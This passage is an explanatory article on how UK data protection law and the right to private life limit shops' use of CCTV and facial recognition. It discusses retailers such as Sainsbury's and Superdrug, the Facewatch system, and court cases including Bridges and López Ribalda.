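# Legal limits on shop CCTV and facial recognition in the UK: data protection law and the right to private life

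## Shop cameras, face matching and the laws that reach them

Shops in the United Kingdom use closed-circuit television (CCTV) to deter theft and keep evidence of it, and they film almost everyone who comes in. A growing number also use facial recognition software, which compares each face with a list of people whom the shop, or another shop, suspects of theft or violence. Parliament has not passed a statute specifically on facial recognition in shops, so the limits come from general law, mainly the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 (DPA 2018), which supplements it. The UK GDPR is the data protection regulation that the UK kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, affects shops less directly, through the Human Rights Act 1998.

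Data protection law covers a recording of a shopper just as it covers a loyalty-card account. It sets stricter conditions for measurements that software takes from a face to recognise someone. Much of the legal argument is therefore about whose faces the software measures and what happens to the results.

### From the camera to the alert

Live facial recognition scans every face that passes a camera and immediately compares it with a watchlist, a set of face images stored by the shop or its supplier. To build the watchlist, staff pick out images of suspected offenders from CCTV footage, and the software turns each image into a biometric template, a numerical description of the face used for matching. At the health and beauty chain Superdrug, a regional security manager must approve each image before it goes to the company that makes the templates, according to the chain's customer privacy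 notice (Superdrug, 2025).

A camera, usually at the entrance, then films people as they walk in. The software detects a face, makes a template of it and compares that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system alerts staff if a score reaches the operator's threshold. Devon and Cornwall Police (2026), whose own system follows the same sequence, call the result a "possible match". That wording is accurate because the score measures how similar two templates are, not the probability that they show the same person. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people on the list but also produces more false matches, in which the two templates belong to different people.

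Facewatch, which has the largest network of live facial recognition in UK shops, makes further checks between scoring a match and alerting the shop. According to its undated public notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, a second algorithm re-examines each match, and the shop receives an alert only if the similarity is at least 99% or a Facewatch analyst considers the faces the same. SecurityBrief UK reported that by mid-2026 the company was describing a human check on every match before an alert goes out.

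The alert shows staff the face, earlier images of the suspect, the percentage, the type of offence and any warning marker, for example for violence. Facewatch leaves the decision to the person who receives the alert, who can look at the shopper and click "no match", do nothing, or follow the shop's procedure. Superdrug sends its staff an email or text with a link to a secure portal, where they verify the match before anyone acts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulated data protection until September 2026. Its guidance for organisations, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, requires the human check to be active and to have a meaningful influence on the outcome. The UK GDPR has stricter rules for decisions in which no human takes part.

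Most shoppers' faces do not produce a match. Superdrug deletes these shoppers' templates, typically in under a second, but generally keeps its ordinary CCTV footage of them for up to 35 days. Facewatch also deletes the template at once but, according to its notice, keeps the detected face images for up to seven days so that a shop can report somebody after the event. Sainsbury's, a supermarket chain and Facewatch client, told customers in *Putting safety first* (2026) that the system immediately deletes any captured image of someone it does not recognise. This conflicts with Facewatch's notice, unless Facewatch has changed its practice since writing it or has a different arrangement for Sainsbury's stores. Quick deletion makes the scan less intrusive, but data protection law still applies because the software has already made and used a template of the shopper's face.

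### Ordinary CCTV and later searches

Ordinary CCTV also films everyone in an area, but it produces only pictures, and somebody has to watch them to recognise a face. Under the UK GDPR, data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics are biometric if they result from "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms that person's unique identification. A face template meets this definition, but a plain recording of a shopper does not. When a shop uses biometric data to identify someone, the data count as special category data, a sensitive class whose use the UK GDPR bans unless a listed condition applies.

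The ICO explained why it treats faces with this much care in a formal opinion, *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021). Unlike a password, a face is hard to change. Someone who unlocks a phone with their face knowingly takes part in a one-to-one check, whereas a camera over a shop door collects templates from everyone within range, often without their knowledge and with little choice. The opinion drew on *Bridges*, the leading case on police use of the technology, in which the judges likened a face template to fingerprints and DNA. The Court of Appeal saw one important difference, because cameras can gather templates on a mass scale without force and without the subject's cooperation or knowledge.

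Retrospective facial recognition runs the same kind of comparison later, on stored footage or photographs. The supermarket chain Tesco tried this in 40 stores with software from the company Auror. Footage of thefts and serious incidents went to trained staff at a central security hub, who could apply face matching to still images, as Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's rolls out Facewatch LFR, Tesco gets retrospective with Auror* reported. Tesco is now to adopt the method across 3,000 stores, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). Such a search starts from an incident, so it need not measure the faces of other shoppers. But software that looks for one suspect in hours of unsorted footage has to make templates of bystanders' faces too. A later search does not alert a guard while the shopper is still in the store, although a match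 can have consequences on the next visit. The ICO applies the ordinary data protection principles to both methods, and for stored images it stresses that the organisation must have obtained them lawfully and must not keep them longer than necessary.

### How many shops, and how much crime

More than 125 retailers, operating thousands of stores, used Facewatch in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. A retailer may have it in only some of its branches. By its own count, the company sent more than 500,000 alerts in 2025, or roughly 42,000 a month. Asian Trader's *Facewatch alerts retailers to nearly 300,000 repeat offender visits* (2026) gives the company's count for the first half of 2026 as 297,433, or just under 50,000 a month. One person who visits several shops can set off many alerts, and an alert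 does not mean that anybody stole anything on that visit.

Sainsbury's has had the fastest publicly reported rollout of facial recognition. It began in September 2025 with two stores, in Sydenham, south London, and in Bath. In January 2026 it reported a 46% fall in theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour at the trial stores and added five more in London (*We must put safety first in our stores*, 2026). By late April it had the system in 40 stores and planned up to 200 by the end of the year. The count had passed 55 by July, with another 150 due before Christmas, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*.

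Retailers justify the expansion with crime figures. Shoplifting offences in England and Wales passed half a million in 2024 for the first time, and *Sainsbury's to launch live facial recognition trial in two stores* (Retail Insight Network, 2025) cited that number alongside news of the trial. The official figures have since fallen, but independent retailers say many thefts never reach the police, as Charlton (2026) reported in *Shoplifting figures fall but independent retailers warn crime remains underreported*. Their objection has some force because the survey that statisticians use to capture unreported crime, reported in the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales*, covers households and people aged 16 and over, not shops.

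A change in police recording also complicates the comparison. IBTimes UK's *Shop Robberies in England and Wales Jump 91% After Recording Changes* (2026) reports that recorded robberies of business property rose by 91% under new rules on how officers log theft and violence in shops. If officers now record as robbery some incidents they used to record as shoplifting, this accounts for part of both the fall in shoplifting and the rise in robbery.

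Sainsbury's emphasises violence more than theft. In April it cited a survey by the shopworkers' union Usdaw, in which 78% of shop workers had experienced verbal abuse, 54% threats and 11% assault. It also cited an estimate by the British Retail Consortium, the trade body, of 1,600 incidents of abuse, threats and violence a day. In January it had given the consortium's figure as 2,000 a day, so by the industry's own figures the problem was large but had shrunk.

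### Who answers for the data

Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A face on a watchlist is personal data even if the shop does not know the person's name, because the shop can pick that person out from everyone else. The controller is the person or company that decides why and how to use the data, and it is legally responsible for that use. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. Processors have their own duties, such as keeping the data secure, but the controller must find a legal ground for the scanning and respond when a shopper asks what data it holds about them.

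Two UK chains with similar cameras have divided these roles differently. Superdrug names itself as the controller. Its supplier makes templates on Superdrug's behalf from images of people who have offended in Superdrug's own stores, and the chain adds no images from the police or other retailers. The supplier is therefore a processor, although Superdrug's notice does not use the word.

Facewatch, by contrast, declares itself a controller for all the personal data it processes. Its guidance to client shops treats the shop as a second controller, responsible for what it enters into the system and how it uses what comes out, and the two sign a data-sharing agreement. The ICO's *Closure letter*, written after the regulator investigated the company, describes a key element of the service as a shared national watchlist, which lets one business receive an alert about a person another business reported.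 The arrangement follows from this product, because Facewatch decides which reports are good enough for the list and how long an entry stays on it. Facewatch runs its system on Amazon's cloud servers and uses Amazon's face matching software for the second check.

The legal test is who in fact makes the decisions, so a supplier that chose whom to list would be a controller even if it called itself a processor in the contract. A shopper with a complaint about Facewatch may therefore have two companies to write to, the one that holds the watchlist entry and the one that employs the person who acted on the alert.

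### Which law binds whom

On 30 September 2026, the Information Commission replaced the ICO as the UK's data protection regulator under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Its board members collectively exercise the powers previously held by one person, the Information Commissioner. The regulator's role, responsibilities and powers are unchanged, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Guidance from before the change still carries the ICO's name. The Commission started with an interim chief executive and no permanent chair. In November, the same department opened a review of the Commission's culture and governance, following an investigation into the former commissioner's conduct (*Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, 2026).

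The Commission polices data protection, which is only one of the routes by which the law reaches a shop's cameras.

| Legal route | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR and DPA 2018, Part 2 | Shops and their suppliers, as controllers or processors | Information Commission; individuals, through the courts |
| DPA 2018, Part 3 | Police and other law enforcement bodies, when they use data for law enforcement | Information Commission; individuals, through the courts |
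| Human Rights Act 1998 | Public authorities such as the police; private shops at most indirectly | The courts, on a claim by the person affected |
| Equality Act 2010 | Anyone who serves the public, shops included; public bodies have extra duties | Individuals, through the courts; Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Civil wrongs such as misuse of private information | Any person or company | The person wronged, by suing |
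| Surveillance Camera Code | Police and local authorities in England and Wales, which must take account of it; shops may follow it voluntarily | No regulator can fine for a breach; courts may take a breach into account |
| Licensing of security staff | Guards and CCTV operators whom a contractor supplies; generally not a shop's own employees | Security Industry Authority, with prosecution for unlicensed work |

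The routes overlap, and a single incident can raise issues that no one body can deal with in full. If a contract guard wrongly ejects a Black shopper after a false match, the shopper may have a data protection complaint against the shop and the supplier, and a discrimination claim if race played a part. The guard's licence may also come into question.

Police officers who use the same technology follow different rules. The Metropolitan Police acknowledge that, as a public body, they must comply with the Human Rights Act and the Equality Act as well as the DPA 2018. In the *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the government presents each live police deployment as limited in time and place, and an officer who receives an alert needs reasonable grounds and a justification before making an arrest. A shop's system can scan customers whenever the shop is open. When a retailer scans faces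 for its own purposes, it is subject to the UK GDPR and Part 2 of the DPA 2018 rather than the Part 3 rules that apply to the police, even if it later hands the result to an officer.

Most of this law is the same throughout the UK, including the UK GDPR, the DPA 2018, the Human Rights Act and the licensing of guards. The Surveillance Camera Code applies only in England and Wales. Scotland has a biometrics commissioner with a separate code, but it covers policing bodies, not shops. Scottish courts have also said less than English ones about when a person can sue for misuse of private information, so a shopper's right to sue on that ground is less certain in Scotland. In Northern Ireland the main difference is in discrimination law. The Equality Act 2010 largely does not apply there, and a shopper would rely on older, separate legislation on race, sex, disability and religious or political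 belief, which the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland enforces.

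## Whether the right to private life binds a shop

A shopper who objects to a face scan could sue a police force for breaching Article 8, but normally cannot sue a retailer for doing so. Article 8 still affects shops indirectly, because judges rely on it when they decide privacy claims between private parties and when they interpret data protection law. Most of the case law on cameras comes from claims against the police or disputes between supermarkets and their staff, and not all of it applies to customers.

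### The Article 8 test

Article 8 allows a public authority to interfere with a person's private life on certain conditions, so a court asks four questions in turn:

1. Has the authority interfered with the person's private life?
2. Was the interference "in accordance with the law"?
3. Did it pursue an aim that Article 8 lists, such as preventing crime or protecting the rights of others?
4. Was it "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means proportionate?

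The European Court of Human Rights hears people's complaints against states under the Convention. Its judgment in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) restates the rules on when a camera interferes with private life. Watching a public place through a camera that records nothing is not in itself an interference. A systematic or permanent record can be one, particularly if it contains pictures of an identified person. The court also considers whether the camera targeted the person, how much privacy they could reasonably expect, and whether anyone used the pictures in a way the person could not have foreseen.

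To be "in accordance with the law", an interference needs some basis in domestic law. That law must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them. It must not give officials discretion so wide that they decide its limits themselves. The rules need not be in a statute. Under the principles in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a police force's published policy can count if it operates within a framework of law and can be effectively enforced.

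UK courts assess proportionality using a test from *Bank Mellat* (2013), a Supreme Court case on financial sanctions. The measure's objective must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, and the measure must be rationally connected to that objective. The court then considers whether something less intrusive would have served that objective acceptably well, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests. A camera meant to catch offenders usually meets the first two requirements easily. Nobody disputed them in *Bridges*, and the proportionality argument on appeal was only about the fair balance.

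### Why a shopper cannot use section 6

Section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right, and section 7 lets the victim sue. Police forces and councils are public authorities, and the Act also includes courts and tribunals. A private body counts as one only if some of its functions are of a public nature, and even then section 6 does not cover its acts that are private in nature.

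When the bill was before Parliament, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Irvine, illustrated the distinction with a private security company. The company would exercise public functions when it ran a contracted-out prison, but it would act privately when it guarded commercial premises. A supermarket that protects its own stock and staff also acts privately, whether it uses a guard, a camera or face matching software.

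Reporting a theft to the police does not make a shop a public authority either. The police must comply with Article 8 when they receive the footage, store it or pass information back. That is why the claimant sued the police in *R (M) v Chief Constable of Sussex Police*, a case about sharing information with a local retail crime partnership. The shop's position would be less certain if it ran a watchlist for the police at their request, because a claimant could argue that it was performing a police function.

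### How Article 8 reaches private disputes

Article 8 also requires the state to protect people's private lives from interference by other private parties. A shopper who thinks UK law gives too little protection against face scanning could complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but only against the United Kingdom, and only after trying the remedies available at home. States can largely choose how to provide this protection, though the court has required criminal laws against the gravest acts, such as rape. For less serious acts between individuals, it lets each state decide whether to pass specific legislation, and checks that existing remedies protect people sufficiently. The lack of a UK statute on facial recognition in shops is therefore not in itself a breach.

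UK courts also have a duty, because section 6 makes them public authorities. The duty affects how they develop existing law, but it does not let them create a general right to sue private parties for intruding on privacy. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to recognise a general claim for invasion of privacy in *Wainwright v Home Office* (2003). In *Campbell v MGN* (2004), it adapted the old law on breach of confidence to protect private information, and this developed into the modern claim for misuse of private information.

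The model Naomi Campbell had sued the publisher of the *Daily Mirror* over details of her treatment for drug addiction and photographs of her outside a Narcotics Anonymous meeting. She won by three votes to two. The judges first considered whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weighed her Article 8 right against the newspaper's freedom of expression. In a claim against a shop, the competing interest would more often be protecting property and staff.

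*Campbell* does not help a shopper who objects only to ordinary CCTV. Baroness Hale, in the majority, thought that a photograph of Campbell going out for a bottle of milk would have disclosed nothing essentially private. A face template gives the shopper a better argument because it can be used to identify them. A person on a watchlist could also object to others learning that they are under suspicion. In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the Supreme Court held that someone under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy about it until charge. That case concerned an official investigation and a news report, so a court would have to decide whether the same expectation applies to a shop's own suspicions. A successful claimant can recover damages, including for distress.

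Data protection law offers a more practical route because it binds shops directly. Section 3 of the Human Rights Act requires courts to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights as far as possible. Those rights also form part of the UK GDPR's own tests. For example, a retailer that relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground must weigh those interests against the "fundamental rights and freedoms" of the people it films. Since regulations took effect at the end of 2023, that phrase has referred to Convention rights under the Human Rights Act. The retailer must therefore consider Article 8 in this weighing, even though it could not breach section 6.

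At first instance in *Bridges*, the judges relied on their conclusions about Article 8 to decide that the police had used personal data lawfully and fairly, and that the processing was strictly necessary. A court can therefore draw on an Article 8 judgment against the police when deciding a data protection claim against a shop, provided it allows for the differences between the police and shops.

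### Hidden cameras over the tills

Two Strasbourg cases concerned supermarkets that had secretly filmed their staff. Karin Köpke was a shop assistant and cashier in Feldberg, Germany. In September 2002 her employer found that the receipts for returned deposit bottles exceeded the value of the bottles the shop had received, and it suspected Köpke and one colleague. Between 7 and 19 October, a detective agency used a hidden camera to film the till in the drinks department for about fifty hours. The supermarket dismissed Köpke for taking about €100. She said the money was tips, but lost in the German courts.

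Köpke complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had failed to protect her private life. In *Karin Köpke v Germany* (2010), the judges unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible as manifestly ill-founded. They accepted that secret filming at work was a considerable intrusion, since an employee has to be there and cannot avoid the camera. But the employer already had an arguable suspicion, targeted only two people, and limited the filming to two weeks and a small area open to the public. Few people handled the recordings, and they used them only for the dismissal and the litigation that followed. The judges agreed with the German courts that no equally effective method would have been less intrusive. They also gave weight to the employer's property rights, the courts' need for evidence and the filming's potential to clear innocent colleagues.

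*López Ribalda* involved larger losses. The manager of a supermarket near Barcelona recorded monthly shortfalls totalling about €82,000 between February and June 2009. On 15 June he installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden ones over the checkouts, but told staff only about the visible ones. After ten days of filming, the company dismissed 14 employees for stealing or helping others to steal. Five of them, three cashiers and two sales assistants, took their case to the European Court of Human Rights.

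A seven-judge chamber found a breach of Article 8 in 2018, mainly because the filming covered all the checkout staff, had no set time limit and lacked the notice Spanish law required. The Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which rehears a few important cases, reversed that decision in 2019. The vote on Article 8 was 14 to three, according to the press release republished by the Finnish Bar Association (Asianajajaliitto, *EIT*, 2019).

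The Grand Chamber set out six factors for national courts to consider when an employer films its staff:

- whether the employer told staff about the filming beforehand;
- how far it intruded, given the place, the duration and the number of people who saw the results;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier the greater the intrusion;
- whether a less intrusive method could have achieved the aim;
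- what consequences followed for the employee, and whether the employer kept to its original purpose;
- what safeguards the employee had, such as a way to complain.

The lack of notice and the serious consequence of losing their jobs both counted in the employees' favour. But the European Court of Human Rights did not consider the intrusion very serious. The checkouts were open to the public, the filming stopped once the employer had identified those responsible, and only three people viewed the recordings before the staff learned of them. The scale of the losses pointed to several thieves acting together, and a warning might have defeated the purpose of the filming. The employees could also have complained to Spain's data protection agency or sought compensation under data protection law, but had done neither. The court therefore found that Spain had not failed in its duty to protect them.

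If a UK shopper takes a case to the European Court of Human Rights without first using the remedies in UK data protection law, the government can argue that protection was already available.

### From staff to customers

Some of this reasoning applies at least as strongly to customers as to staff. Customers are also in a place open to the public, where the judges thought a person could expect much less privacy than in an office or a cloakroom. They are usually on camera for minutes, while a cashier is filmed for a whole shift, and most customers can shop elsewhere. A retailer with ordinary, clearly signposted CCTV therefore has a stronger defence than either of the employers who hid their cameras.

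Live facial recognition is harder to defend on these precedents. Both employers were responding to specific losses and filmed a small area for two weeks or less. A shop that scans faces at its entrance does so indefinitely and has no reason to suspect most of the people it scans. Even for employees, the Grand Chamber did not accept that the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing could justify hidden cameras. A retailer can answer that its scanning is not hidden, that it deletes most templates almost at once, and that theft by customers is harder to trace to a few suspects than theft from a till. These points are relevant to the balance, but neither case decides the result because neither employer used facial recognition.

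The German labour appeal court noted that the hidden camera had also filmed customers at Köpke's till, and that filming them secretly was not permitted. This did not help Köpke, who could not rely on other people's rights. The court's point was also based on German data protection law, which required visible notice of cameras in areas open to the public, rather than on Article 8.

The European Court of Human Rights ended its decision in *Köpke* by cautioning that the competing interests might carry different weight in future, as more sophisticated technology made greater intrusions possible. The case involved a video camera and a few tapes, so a claimant whose face is scanned at a shop door could fairly use the passage to argue that the old balance no longer holds.

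### What other Strasbourg cases add

*Peck v United Kingdom* (2003) concerned the disclosure of lawfully recorded footage. Cameras run by Brentwood council in Essex had filmed Geoffrey Peck in the street with a knife, around the time he tried to kill himself. The council released the pictures to the media, and people who knew him recognised him. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8, because the disclosure went far beyond anything he could have foreseen when he was in the street. Under data protection law, too, a shop with good grounds to record a customer needs a separate justification for circulating the picture.

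In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted. The law allowed them to do this indefinitely, whatever the offence. The Grand Chamber held that storing data about someone's private life interferes with Article 8, whether or not anyone later uses it, and that this blanket retention was disproportionate. A person on a shop's watchlist is closer to this situation than a passer-by whose template the software deletes at once, because the list may hold the template of someone who has never been charged. But a face template contains much less information than a DNA sample, and shop watchlists normally have time limits.

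*Glukhin v Russia* (2023) dealt with facial recognition. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found images of the demonstration on social media and, on his account, used facial recognition to identify him and then to locate him in the metro. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his protest. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had breached his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially when the recognition is live. But the case concerned a state pursuing a peaceful protester for a minor offence, and a shop looking for a repeat thief has a better reason to use the technology. The judgment helps shoppers mainly because it treats live face matching as particularly intrusive.

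### The South Wales case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought his claim with support from the organisation Liberty. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Bridges was near the cameras on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and nobody stopped him.

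In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the police argued that Bridges could not expect privacy in a public place and that the software had discarded his data almost immediately, before anyone could see it. The High Court rejected both arguments. A face is visible to everyone, but so are the ridges on a fingertip, and a fingerprint is still private information. Article 8 applied as soon as the system captured and processed the data, "even momentarily". Quick deletion therefore could not prevent an interference, though it could make one easier to justify. The same reasoning fits the brief scan of a customer at a shop entrance.

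The High Court nevertheless dismissed the whole claim. Bridges appealed on five grounds, and the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of them in August 2020. South Wales Police did not seek a further appeal.

| Ground of appeal | Result | Reason | Nearest equivalent for a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interference was not "in accordance with the law" | Succeeded | No clear limits on whom police could put on a watchlist or where they could scan | No direct equivalent; a shop must comply with data protection law |
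| The interference was disproportionate | Failed | The benefits were potentially great and the impact on Bridges minor | Tests of necessity and proportionality in data protection law |
| The data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of risks, was inadequate | Succeeded | It assumed that the scanning did not infringe Article 8 | The UK GDPR requires a DPIA before high-risk processing |
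| The High Court should have ruled on the force's appropriate policy document, which explains how it protects sensitive data | Failed | The court did not need to decide, as both scans came before the DPA 2018 took effect | Many conditions in the DPA 2018 require a shop to have such a document |
| The force breached the public sector equality duty | Succeeded | It had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias | The duty does not bind shops, but the ban on discrimination does |

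The appeal on legality depended on what the judges called the "who" and "where" questions. One police document allowed officers to list people "where intelligence is required", which could have meant anyone of interest to the force. Another described the kinds of event at which officers had used the system, but set no limits on where they could use it next. The judges accepted that the DPA 2018 was an important part of the legal framework, but not sufficient by itself. They also wanted the rules to require automatic and almost immediate deletion when there was no match. Facewatch's notice lets it keep detected faces for up to seven days, so it does not fully follow that model.

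This part of the judgment does not apply directly to a private shop. Article 8 requires a legal basis to stop officials from using public power arbitrarily. A company needs no special power to run a camera, because it may do what the law does not forbid. A court would ask whether Sainsbury's had complied with the UK GDPR, not whether it had a sufficiently precise legal mandate to scan faces. The "who" and "where" questions are still relevant, since a retailer that cannot explain why a person is on its list, or why a particular store needs the system, will struggle to show that its use of the data is fair and necessary.

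Campaigners can also argue that if general data protection law was not enough to control the police, it cannot satisfy the state's duty to protect people from shops. This argument has some force, because a shop's system may scan people far more often than a police van does. But the comparison is imperfect, because a shop cannot arrest anyone in the way the police can, and Strasbourg gives a state more freedom when it regulates private parties than when its own officers interfere with a right. The remedies that counted against the claimants in *López Ribalda* came from general data protection law, so campaigners would probably need to prove that the UK's remedies do not work in practice.

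The decision on proportionality gives retailers some support, though less than the result suggests. Bridges argued that the court should count the effect on everyone the police had scanned. The Court of Appeal said that a negligible impact does not become weightier simply because it also falls on other people. But it was considering two specific deployments, and it accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require a court to consider everybody affected. The High Court had relied on the limited time and area of each deployment, the publicity about it and the absence of any wrongful arrest. A shop that scans customers every day for years cannot rely on the same time limits. The appeal judges also did not need to decide proportionality, because the police had already lost on legality.

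### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

Six years later, the Metropolitan Police won on the issue that South Wales Police had lost. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge had stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after facial recognition software matched him with an image of his brother. They threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the force adopted later that year.

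Two High Court judges dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) on 21 April. The Metropolitan Police policy allowed live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations, or where intelligence suggested that a wanted person was likely to be present. It also set criteria for watchlists and required senior approval and a proportionality assessment for every deployment. The judges held that these rules left officers some discretion but did not allow arbitrary decisions. They also rejected the argument that the technology had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*.

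Thompson and Carlo had not challenged the policy as disproportionate, so the judgment does not decide whether the benefits justify scanning everyone who passes. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. LBC reported that both claimants said they would try to challenge the ruling.

No UK court appears to have ruled on facial recognition by a shop, although a small claim could have been missed because county court judgments often go unreported. In the first reported case, *Bridges* will be strong authority that even a momentary scan interferes with private life. Neither of the police cases settles whether preventing theft justifies that interference, which will mostly be a question of data protection law.

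## Running ordinary CCTV lawfully

Before filming customers, a shop must decide what the cameras are for and find a legal ground for that purpose in Article 6 of the UK GDPR. It does not need customers' consent, which would be hard to get validly from everyone who walks in. Many of the practical rules follow from the purpose, because a shop may collect and keep only what the purpose requires.

### Purpose and legal ground

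Most shops install cameras to deter theft, protect staff and keep evidence. They must document that purpose and tell the public about it, according to the ICO's general CCTV guidance (*How can we comply with the data protection principles*). A shop can put the footage to a new use only if that use is compatible with the original purpose, the people in it consent, or the law clearly gives the shop that task. A retailer that installed cameras to catch thieves cannot simply start using them to time staff breaks. But if a camera meant for monitoring queues records a theft, the shop can use the recording where this is necessary to prevent or report crime, under the "crime compatibility condition" (ICO's *Crime compatibility condition*).

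Article 6 now lists seven legal grounds, of which two are realistic for most shop cameras. The older one is legitimate interests, which involves a three-part test:

1. **Purpose:** does the shop, or someone else, have a legitimate interest in the filming?
2. **Necessity:** does the shop need to film people to serve that interest?
3. **Balance:** do the interests, rights or freedoms of the people on camera override it?

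Suppose a convenience store keeps losing spirits from one aisle. Preventing theft is a legitimate interest, but to show that CCTV is necessary, the owner must consider whether something less intrusive would work. *The ICO gets involved in the fight against shoplifting*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, mentions mirrors, the position of the checkouts and locking valuable items away. A locked cabinet might protect the spirits but would not help identify someone who threatens a cashier, so whether CCTV is necessary can depend on its purpose.

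The balance depends largely on what customers reasonably expect and how the filming could affect them. Most people expect a camera over a shop aisle, and the footage does them little harm if the shop deletes it after a few weeks without anyone watching it. A camera that recorded conversations at an in-store pharmacy counter would be much harder to justify. The owner should write down the reasoning in a legitimate interests assessment before filming starts.

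### The ground added in 2025

Since 5 February 2026, shops have been able to use a different ground, the recognised legitimate interest. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a list of approved purposes to the UK GDPR, including national security, emergencies and the protection of vulnerable people. The crime condition matters most to shops. It covers processing necessary for "detecting, investigating or preventing crime" or for "apprehending or prosecuting offenders".

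A shop that relies on this condition does not have to weigh its interests against those of the people it films. The ICO's *What is the recognised legitimate interest basis?* explains that Parliament has already treated the listed purposes as in the public interest. The shop therefore needs no legitimate interests assessment, but it should record why the condition applies. It can instead keep relying on legitimate interests.

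The shop must still show that the processing is necessary, so the change is smaller than it first appears. The ICO takes this to mean that it must be a targeted and proportionate way of achieving the purpose, with no reasonable and less intrusive alternative. Judging proportionality still involves some of the old weighing. The shop must also still use footage fairly, which rules out uses that people would not reasonably expect or that harm them without justification. It must tell people that it relies on the new ground and which condition it is using, according to the law firm Hunton's *UK ICO publishes guidance on recognized legitimate interest basis*.

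People filmed under either ground can object for reasons specific to their situation. To keep using an objector's data, the shop must generally show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or that it needs the data for a legal claim. Although the 2025 Act removes the weighing of interests at the start, a person can still require it by objecting.

The ICO's *Crime condition* gives the example of a shop whose CCTV shows a customer hiding expensive items inside a coat, paying only for the goods in the basket and leaving. The owner obscures everyone else in the footage and relies on the crime condition to send it to the police. Recording every customer all day is a far broader use of data. "Preventing crime" is wide enough to cover that too, but the shop would still have to justify where it puts its cameras and how long it keeps the footage. The condition does not cover other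 purposes, such as investigating a customer's fall or checking how staff serve people. A shop that also uses its cameras for those purposes may find it simpler to rely on legitimate interests for the whole system.

### Fees, cameras and signs

A business that uses CCTV must pay the regulator, the ICO, an annual data protection fee, according to its *Data protection fee self assessment*. The fee depends on staff numbers and turnover. The ICO's *Changes to the data protection fee* lists the rates since 17 February 2025 as £52 for the smallest organisations, £78 for small and medium ones and £3,763 for large ones. Paying by direct debit reduces the fee by £5.

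The shop will usually need a data protection impact assessment before switching the cameras on, because the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considers most surveillance systems risky enough to require one. The assessment should cover what each camera captures. In one of the ICO's examples, a café owner finds that the camera over the entrance also captures the inside of a nearby flat, and narrows its view to the doorway.

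Signs should be visible before people enter the area the cameras cover, with more inside. They need to give the purpose of the cameras and a way to contact the operator, such as a phone number or website. A shop does not have to name itself if it is obviously the operator. A privacy notice on its website can provide the details, but is not enough by itself because customers have no reason to look for it before they come in.

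### Keeping footage and giving people copies

UK law sets no maximum period for keeping CCTV footage. A shop should keep it only long enough for incidents to come to light and be investigated, according to the ICO's *CCTV checklist report*. If staff check stock every week, they should discover most thefts within days, so six months of recordings would be hard to defend. The ICO rejects a recorder's factory setting as a reason to keep footage for six months. The ICO's *CCTV policy* (2025) sets a retention period of one month for its own offices, close to Superdrug's 35 days. A shop can keep a particular recording for longer if, for example, the police ask it to preserve evidence.

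Only authorised staff should be able to view or copy the footage, and the shop should encrypt it where possible. A live screen at the till may show customers only what they can already see around them, but one showing a stockroom or corridor should face away from the public. The shop needs to check the recorder's clock regularly, since a wrong time could make the footage misleading as evidence.

Anyone on camera can ask the shop for a copy of the footage that shows them. The shop normally has one calendar month to provide it, according to the law firm LegalVision, and may have to blur other people first. Customers can also ask the shop to erase the images or restrict their use. Deleting footage soon after it is recorded protects most customers' privacy, but it means that someone whom staff wrongly accuse of theft needs to ask quickly for a recording that could clear them.

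### Sound, changing rooms and body-worn cameras

Recording sound needs a much stronger justification than recording pictures, because it captures what people say to friends, partners or staff. The ICO expects shops to switch sound recording off by default and use it only in exceptional circumstances, such as when a staff member presses a trigger switch. The shop must have evidence of a specific problem that it cannot solve without sound. It must also make clear to customers that it is recording sound, in addition to displaying the ordinary CCTV signs.

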